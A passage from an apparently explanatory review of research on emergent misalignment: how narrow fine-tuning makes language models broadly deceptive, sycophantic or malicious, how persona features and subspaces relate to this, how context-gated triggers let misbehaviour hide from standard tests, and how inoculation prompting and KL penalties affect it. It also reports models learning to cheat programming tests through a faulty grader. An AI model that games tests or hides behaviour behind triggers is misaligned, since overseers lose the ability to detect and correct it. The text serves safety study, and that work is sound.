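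A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

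In the most informative part of the experiment, a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Writing insecure code is helpful if someone asks for it and closer to sabotage if they don't, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such an answer.

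This control has not worked in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the security-course version. If there was a real difference, it was the opposite of the one expected.

### How much the rate varies

Many datasets besides insecure code cause the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Every dataset caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one, so safety training did not protect the model.

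Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, giving it a high score whenever its advice was wrong. It too became broadly misaligned, even though it had no examples of bad advice to imitate. A single score per answer carries very little information about what character to adopt, which suggests that the model could already produce a harmful character. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

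Open models differ widely in how much they change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight of them on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

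A model that was deceptive in 60 percent of answers before training and 80 percent afterwards would have a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 |
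| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Model size doesn't predict the ranking. The two newest models changed least, but among the others, newer models didn't consistently change less. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage to its abilities, since it lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and another run might give a somewhat different figure.

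The zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret because it may reflect the training method more than how firmly the model's character is fixed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, LoRA, may affect this model less because it changed the attention layers in only 16 of the model's 64 blocks. Other researchers used different data to make Qwen3.6-27B, from the same series, highly misaligned.

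Whether fine-tuning appears to have changed these models also depends on the questions asked. When Domingues and colleagues used Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average misalignment rate after training on insecure code was zero. When they used their own test, they found that the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18, so a developer who relied on the eight questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

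### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features. They ran the test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

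The strongest of the ten features was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers had chosen the feature partly for its effect on misalignment, so that effect isn't surprising. The stronger evidence is that the same feature became active after training on many different subjects, and that its activity alone separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity was also a more sensitive measure than the test questions. It rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, but no misaligned answers appeared until the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice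 and 75 percent for code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the likely sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that pre-training gives a model many characters, including bad ones, though it doesn't prove that the stories created the features.

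### Why training might favor a character

Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies a bad persona because it makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of two characters, a villain with probability π and the usual assistant with probability 1 − π. If the villain gives a particular answer with probability a and the assistant gives it with probability b, the model's probability of that answer is

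p = π·a + (1 − π)·b

Training on the answer adjusts the weights to increase log p. Let θ be the villain's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). Then the rate at which log p rises with θ is

∂ log p / ∂θ = π·a/p − π

By Bayes' theorem, π·a/p is the probability that the villain wrote the answer, given what it says. The push toward the villain is therefore this probability minus π, the villain's probability before the answer. With invented values of π = 1 percent, a = 60 percent and b = 2 percent, a hidden security flaw raises the villain's probability to 23 percent, so the push is 0.22. If a user asks for flawed code for a course, both characters will supply it, so a equals b and the push is zero. Because π is the same for every question in this example, raising it to make the flawed code more likely also changes the answers about dictators.

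But training could fit the same data by raising b, which would teach the assistant to write flawed code without changing its other behavior. The calculation doesn't show why training would favor the broader change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable. If they are right, a model trained only to fit the bad advice will tend to become bad in general unless something in the training prevents it.

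Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules to see whether any would let the model learn the advice equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. None did so to any meaningful degree. In most cases, the better a model fitted its training data, the more misaligned it became. However, changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for a different solution, so their result doesn't rule out others.

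A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes many weights at once, and some of the changes that help with the narrow task might affect unrelated behavior by accident. The two explanations differ on whether bad code and bad behavior in general are already linked before fine-tuning.

### A persona subspace present before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B by looking for the link in advance. The model generated a response and then processed it twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the activations over its tokens had to come from the description of the speaker.

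For each of four fields, including code and sports, he found the four directions that best captured these differences. All combinations of those four directions form a subspace. Each activation vector in this model has 5,120 numbers, so two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between fields averaged 0.513. The model therefore represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way, even before any harmful fine-tuning.

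Nadaf then removed the shared part from the activations throughout training on bad advice. If u₁ to u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·u_k)u_k

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The table compares this with three other interventions.

| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Comparison |
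|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to the model before any fine-tuning | up to 45.4% misaligned | no misalignment with a random direction |
| Removed from activations after training | 36.0% of the misalignment gone | no reduction with a random subspace |
| Removed from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with no removal |

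The first two results are strong evidence that the subspace matters. In the second, misalignment rose steadily with the amount added, and at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. The subspace overlapped with the Assistant Axis, so removing it might merely have interfered with the assistant character. Nadaf repeated the experiment without the overlapping part, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0 percent.

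The last row may be compatible with the first. Filtering the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights, stops the trained matrices from writing into the subspace directly. But later layers can still turn other changes in the activations into changes in the subspace, which is one plausible reason the filter failed. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so they aren't exactly comparable.

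Attempts to edit the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona directions, but this part was only 0.3 percent of the total, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment. In another, he cleared the subspace from the outputs of certain matrices. Steering then restored the misaligned tendency to its strength in the unedited model, and about 97 percent of the direction had re-formed in the cleared subspace. All three edits used closely related methods, and he acknowledges that a different kind might work better.

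Removing the subspace during training has a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give (its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0.000). The subspace may carry harmful character in general, or removing it may have left the model unable to learn any kind of bad behavior. We can't tell which from this experiment, partly because both measurements came from the same judge's ratings. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the trained behavior may not depend on the subspace alone.

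Nadaf's comparison of insecure code with the security-course version gives more modest support to the idea that the model infers a character. In 69 percent of the question groups, the first training step pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly for the insecure version. The difference was only about 7 percent of the push common to both. By a measure that ignores the size of the step, training on ordinary friendly chat pushed the model in that direction more than insecure code did. Some of the drift therefore seems unrelated to bad intent, as the rival explanation would predict.

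Nadaf started from a finished assistant, so his results don't show whether the subspace comes from pre-training or post-training.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers have been too quick to explain the effect by an evil persona. They regard it as ordinary generalization, which is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they took the activations h(x) for a question x in the model before fine-tuning and compared them with the average c over the training questions:

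distance(x) = 1 − cosine similarity of h(x) and c

Researchers fine-tuned several models, mostly with around 30 billion parameters, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. Distance from the training data therefore predicts in advance which questions will get the most harmful answers after fine-tuning.

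The −0.73 figure overstates the relationship for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues used a different method to predict scores on single questions after fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. That is still impressive, because they used only activations from before the fine-tuning.

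The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained models on the same content in two formats, as requests for advice and as programming tasks, and report that the programming format caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. Format might explain why insecure code has weaker effects than bad advice, since most test questions look more like requests for advice.

There may not be a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions extracted after training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. Nadaf had found a similarity of 0.90 between the directions of three fine-tuned models,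 but all three had been trained on bad advice, so the similarity may partly reflect a shared format.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had instead told in the prompt to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the insecure-code data, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the prompted models, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it was −0.66 for one model and 0.69 for another. When the prompt contained eight evil examples, harmfulness rose with distance (0.43).

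This is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona everywhere, but it is less effective against the idea that fine-tuning makes a bad persona more probable, especially in contexts like those in the training data. If so, π in the mixture calculation would depend on the question. Distance also doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code gives malicious answers to other questions rather than merely careless ones. The persona account at least offers an explanation.

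Their tests with small wording changes are further evidence against a fixed evil character. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but different additions changed the average harmfulness of the answers by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

### Predicting the spread from one field to another

Given how often a model shows a trained trait in one field, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried to predict how often it shows the trait in another. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, using many different training settings. For each pair of fields, they fitted

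Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90 percent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 70 percent of the time. If β were 0.4, the home-repair rate would be about 50 percent. At a medical rate of 50 percent, both values of β give a home-repair rate of 31 percent, so a lower β reduces the home-repair rate only when the medical rate is above 50 percent.

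When training changed every layer, one line fitted all the models well for each pair of fields. Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay or a lower LoRA rank, barely changed the slope. They reduced unsafe advice in the new field mainly by making the model learn it less well in the training field. A line fitted to four models predicted a fifth less accurately, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

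Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model something in one field and limit its spread to others by choosing which weights to change.

Late-layer training did not confine sycophancy to the training field. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the model was sycophantic about as often in the new field as in the training field. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. Even if late-layer training confines one trait, it may not confine others.

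### Training a model against its own beliefs

Harmful content isn't necessary for the effect. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had the model rewrite its own mistakes several times to make them worse, then sorted the answers into five levels by how wrong they were. The model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematics errors, and to more than 60 percent after training on the worst. Training on correct answers didn't change the original model's rate.

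The models stated the wrong answers they had learned, but when given a choice of answers, they still put more probability on the correct ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They use "belief" in a practical sense, to mean these probabilities and the output of a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones.

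To test the idea with less absurd data, the researchers trained separate models on false versions of 12 recent facts. One version of the data came from a model told to assert the false claim, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The instruction and the story were removed before training. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it generally believed the false claim more. Among models trained on the version without a story, the correlation between misalignment and remaining belief in the truth was 0.96, leaving out one outlier. Persona vectors detected falsehoods in both datasets but could not identify which was more damaging.

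These results fit the security-course control fairly well. Repeating a falsehood reveals little about someone's character unless they know it is false. In the mixture calculation, an honest assistant would rarely give an answer it knows to be false, so training on such answers favors a dishonest character. But the two datasets also differ in their wording, and 12 facts are too few to establish that belief is the cause.

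In apparent contrast, Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training it on obviously wrong advice. This may be because their scoring excluded satirical or absurd answers, which models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more often.

### Several kinds of bad character

Fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than turn up one bad persona. Domingues and colleagues compared all 104 of their fine-tuned models and found that results on Betley and colleagues' eight questions tracked the total amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, the median gap on the behavior where a pair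 differed most was 0.28, compared with a gap of 0.07 when the same model was retested on different samples of questions.

Deception and discrimination accounted for most of the large disagreements. Gemma-4-31B, for example, looks stable by its overall shift of 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425. The deception figure needs careful interpretation because the models in this study already had deception rates of 46 to 70 percent before fine-tuning, and the formula magnifies increases when a rate has little room to rise.

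Wang and colleagues also found that the kind of misalignment GPT-4o developed varied with its fine-tuning data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Several of the ten features they identified concerned sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

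Fine-tuning therefore seems better described as strengthening a mixture of related characters and styles, rather than one bad persona, with the mixture depending on the data. This keeps the persona account's main insight, that traits learned together in pre-training tend to reappear together. It also makes the account harder to test, because a mixture of enough personas could match almost any pattern of behavior. Predicting that pattern from the data before training would be much stronger evidence than identifying the personas afterwards.

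### How easily the earlier character gives way

The assistant's good behavior was at least easy to displace, and its original character may have been superficial. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples, a tiny amount compared with the rest of a model's training, can make an assistant recommend crimes. Turner and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment with just a rank-one change to a single matrix.

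But the original character is easy to restore. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. Since so few examples could restore the original character, the insecure code probably never erased it. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviors did not fully return to their original levels.

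Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more skeptical about such recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within about 40 examples and seemed to become immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the second round did cause misalignment. Nadaf points out that the difference in length was in answers Rao and colleagues generated for their own study, so it doesn't directly undermine earlier findings. But it shows how the effect of an irrelevant property of the data can look like a lasting change in character.

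The new character doesn't completely replace the old one. Rao and colleagues' models would volunteer dangerous advice in response to a harmless question. But when the researchers gave them openly harmful requests, the models' responses remained largely the same as before and showed no strong sign of misalignment. A consistently malicious person would presumably give harmful answers in both cases.

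The experiments are good evidence against the claim that post-training leaves a model with a single character that small weight changes can't dislodge. They don't show that the weights contained no stable tendencies, since the original assistant behaved well across a wide range of ordinary questions. After fine-tuning, the same model drew on other characters it could already represent, and it took little training to change which character was the default.

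Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that after retraining, a model's bad character can disappear from general tests but still show up when prompts resemble the original training data. General tests are therefore limited evidence that retraining has removed it.

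## Trained behavior that appears only in some contexts

Training can teach a model a conditional rule, such as being polite unless the user mentions boats. The weights store the whole rule, but the rudeness appears only when a user mentions boats. Such behavior is context-gated, meaning the model learned it in training but shows it only when the context has certain features. Some developers build these gates deliberately, for example to make a model use an ability only after it receives a password. Fine-tuning can also create them by accident.

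Suppose an assistant is rude in 80 percent of conversations about boats and in no others. If one conversation in a thousand is about boats, 0.08 percent of its conversations are rude. At a marina where half are about boats, 40 percent are rude. A test that never mentions boats gives a rate of zero, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily help, because it can repeat the same contexts. For example, researchers often ask a fine-tuned model Betley and colleagues' eight questions 100 times each, which produces 800 answers but covers only eight contexts.

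### How fine-tuning creates a gate

A small calculation shows how a gate can form. Write the log-odds of some bad behavior as

log-odds = b + g·t

where t is 1 if the context has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The general tendency is b, and g is how much the feature adds. Before fine-tuning, let b be −6 and g be 0, so the model misbehaves 0.25 percent of the time everywhere.

Fine-tuning the model on bad examples that all have the feature raises b and g equally, because only their sum affects how probable these examples are. When the sum reaches 2, b is −2 and g is 4. The model then misbehaves 88 percent of the time with the feature, but also 12 percent of the time without it.

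A developer might try to prevent this by mixing in good examples that lack the feature. These lower b again, and the bad examples raise g to compensate. With b at −6 and g at 8, the rate without the feature returns to 0.25 percent, but the rate with it stays at 88 percent. If the developer instead trains on the good examples after the bad ones, b falls but g stays at 4, because t is 0 in all the good examples. The rate with the feature then falls to 12 percent, still about 50 times the rate without it.

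Real models can respond to many features, and changes to their weights don't divide neatly into two numbers. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest much the same explanation for their results: fine-tuning fits bad data partly by shifting a model's overall tendencies and partly by tying new tendencies to features such as code templates.

### Bad data diluted or followed by good data

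Dubiński and colleagues tested three treatments for emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the bad data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the bad data. All three reduced misalignment on the usual eight questions, but the misalignment returned when the prompts resembled the training data.

For one test of mixing, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on a set with 20 percent fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA didn't fall. But when the researchers reworded the questions to involve the sea, some answers were misaligned: 8.7 percent when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

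These rates are low, but the training data contained only recipes, and the misaligned answers weren't about food. A particular topic triggered misalignment that was much broader than the training data.

The other experiments used insecure code, with ordinary helpful conversations as the good data. The cue was a system prompt instruction to format the answer as a Python string. For models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, the cue was a similar remark about preparing a class.

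| Training | Model | Standard questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Without the cue, the mixed models looked safe even when 90 percent of their training data was insecure code. With the cue, the average rate of unsafe answers rose with the share of insecure code, although on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A developer therefore can't assume that reducing the share of insecure code will make a model safer on every question.

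Good data worked far better after the bad data than mixed in with it, as we would expect from the calculation. The rate with the cue, 0.41 percent, is small and came mostly from two of the eight questions, but it is about ten times the rate without the cue. Wang and colleagues had reported that much less retraining nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. The higher rate with the cue suggests testing such recoveries with prompts that resemble the original data.

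The last row qualifies the result of the security-course control in the original insecure-code study, where models seemed harmless after training. The cue that revealed the problem was a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors and was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers with the same cue, so the wording alone doesn't cause them. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

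### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn from data that also contains bad behavior. In inoculation prompting, which two groups led by Tan and Wichers introduced in 2025, the developer leaves the bad replies in the data unchanged but tells the model in the training prompts that the behavior is wanted or allowed. For example, the developer might tell the model that it is malicious, or that cheating is acceptable on a coding task. The developer removes these statements when people use the model.

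Including the statement in the training prompt leaves the model with less to learn. In the calculation above, suppose the statement alone raises the log-odds of misbehavior from −6 to −1. Training then has to raise them by only 3 more, instead of 8, to reach 2. If half of that increase goes to b, then b ends at −4.5, and the model misbehaves 1.1 percent of the time without the statement, compared with 12 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies. With the statement in the prompt, the rate is still 88 percent.

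On this account, a statement that already draws out more of the behavior should protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation. The same paper adds that an assistant with safety training may reject a request to misbehave, so in practice the statement often fails to produce the behavior. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly holds that inoculation works by moving the triggers for harmful behavior out of the contexts in which people normally use the model.

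Behavior trained under one system prompt may also appear under very different ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models later gave misaligned answers, at rates of up to 31 percent depending on the prompt, when the system prompt merely called the model truth-seeking, or direct and honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code did not react to these harmless prompts in this way.

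Even an instruction with the opposite meaning to the one used in training can trigger the trained behavior. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, all in one unusual format. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers when a test question asked for that format. To inoculate against this, the researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, inoculation failed in one model and worked well in most of the others. When given the training instruction again, the other nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. They also did so fairly often when told never to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but led others to give the name up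 to 90 percent of the time.

Those results depend a lot on the choice of instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues instead told models to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might, inoculation worked in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the name back. Broader misalignment changed much less than the name did. It was 11 percent without inoculation, 6 percent with inoculation and no system prompt, and 13 percent with inoculation and the training instruction restored.

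*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behavior to an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. Misaligned answers often persisted when the sentence containing the word was negated or when the word was replaced with English synonyms. The behavior apparently depended more on the presence of related words than on what the sentence meant, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

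Using the inoculation prompt only on training examples that contain the bad behavior can confine that behavior to fewer contexts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gave the clean examples an ordinary assistant prompt, and on average less of the unwanted behavior leaked into other contexts than when every example had the inoculation prompt. Varied ordinary prompts reduced the leakage further, but a single ordinary prompt increased it when the unwanted trait was a poetic style. The clean examples serve the same purpose as the good data in the mixing experiments, so the inoculation prompt presumably still triggers the behavior.

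### Whose answers the model learns from

Dubiński and colleagues also looked at where the training replies came from. In the experiments with insecure code, the bad replies came from a source other than the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, which is called on-policy training. If the model already gives the bad replies when it reads the inoculation prompt, it should have little left to learn from them.

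Researchers told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each model's lies. To leave GPT-4.1 something to learn from its own lies, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". With the training prompt present, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on Qwen's lies, compared with 11.6 percent after training on its own. Training on its own lies also stopped prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt from triggering misaligned answers. The benefit varied by model and was small for Qwen3-32B in a related test.

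Reasoning seems to help too, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after training on lies that Qwen had written without reasoning first, and 3.1 percent after training on lies with Qwen's reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation prompt, because it states a harmless motive for lying. But when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the rate was 6.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning text in the training data.

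Developers use inoculation on real products. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning and reported that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude. Those models learned from their own replies and reasoned throughout, so their gates may well be weaker than the ones in these small experiments. But the tests measured the models' behavior without the inoculation prompt. In the same work, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

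### Why some behavior spreads to every prompt

A behavior trained under one system prompt may appear only under that prompt, or it may spread to every other prompt. It spread when OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and its chatbot began mentioning goblins where they didn't belong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four behaviors: mentioning goblins, sycophancy, concise reasoning and cheating on programming tests.

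Their hypothesis is that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, plus local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default should change the shared persona, and the behavior should spread. Training under a prompt far from the default should change only a local one. They measured the outcome as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

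To measure how far a prompt is from the default, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts placed after the prompt, did the same without a system prompt, and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. They then fine-tuned 120 models, covering every combination of two base assistants, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. Distance measured before training correlated with narrowness afterwards at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default, but the results show that it rises with distance.)

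Correlation alone can't show that the default persona causes the spread, so Zhao and colleagues also trained models in two stages. They first taught a behavior with no system prompt, then continued training under a different prompt. The table covers the cases where both stages taught the same behavior. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with the behavior under the stage-two prompt, then the average percentage under other prompts.

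| Training | Mentioning goblins | Sycophancy | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 40.2 / 46.4 | 60.5 / 52.3 | 74.2 / 64.5 |
| Stage two only | 63.8 / 0.4 | 67.1 / 46.1 | 78.0 / 27.0 |
| Both stages | 72.8 / 68.0 | 77.5 / 70.8 | 76.8 / 71.0 |

With stage two training alone, the model mentioned goblins almost only under the prompt paired with them in training. When stage one came first, the same stage two training also raised goblin mentions under other prompts, from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. Much of this spread to other prompts was present before stage two, so the drop in narrowness from about 63 points to 5 makes the effect look larger than it is.

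The pairs with different behaviors are better evidence. Training a model on goblins with no system prompt lowered the narrowness of the sycophancy it learned later, from 20.7 points to 7.4. Goblins have nothing to do with sycophancy, so the first stage must have changed how the model separates one context from another.

In a more direct test, the researchers moved a playful-mentor persona close to the default by training the model to answer web text under the mentor prompt exactly as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught the model to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the cheating spread everywhere. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Aligning two unrelated personas in a comparison run also lowered narrowness for sycophancy to 16.9, so some of that drop comes from extra training of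 any kind.

The hypothesis helps explain why an inoculation prompt about an evil assistant can work. A villain is far from the default persona, so what the model learns while playing one should tend to appear mainly in that persona. The hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would call itself Hitler after an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. All the contexts in this study were fixed system prompts, and nobody has shown that the same distances predict what happens in long conversations.

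### Preserving the default persona

Zhao and colleagues used their hypothesis to design a penalty that keeps a model's default behavior in place while it learns something else. Training minimizes

ordinary training loss + KL(original model's replies ‖ new model's replies)

where both sets of replies are to prompts with no system prompt. They tried this on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a sentence giving a random code as the system prompt. Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 60.7 percent of the time with the code and 49.3 percent with other prompts. This is close to the first case in the calculation, where bad examples alone raise b along with g. With the penalty, the rates were 61.3 and 4.6 percent.

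Anyone who tested the second model without the code would think it much safer than the first, and in ordinary use it would be. But it is just as misaligned as the first when the code appears, so a method that confines bad behavior to its training context also makes that behavior harder to find.

The penalty had a larger effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted a test function written by the model. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat in about 50 percent of replies, averaged over four system prompts, including one that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2 percent of replies under each prompt, including the one used in training, and still improved at programming. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to find the trick by chance, so training had fewer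 chances to reward it.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, inoculation prompting reduced the average rate of cheating only to about 38 percent, and the results varied greatly between runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a 75 to 90 percent reduction, but they measured the broader misalignment that follows from learning to cheat, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Behavior that fades when other text comes first

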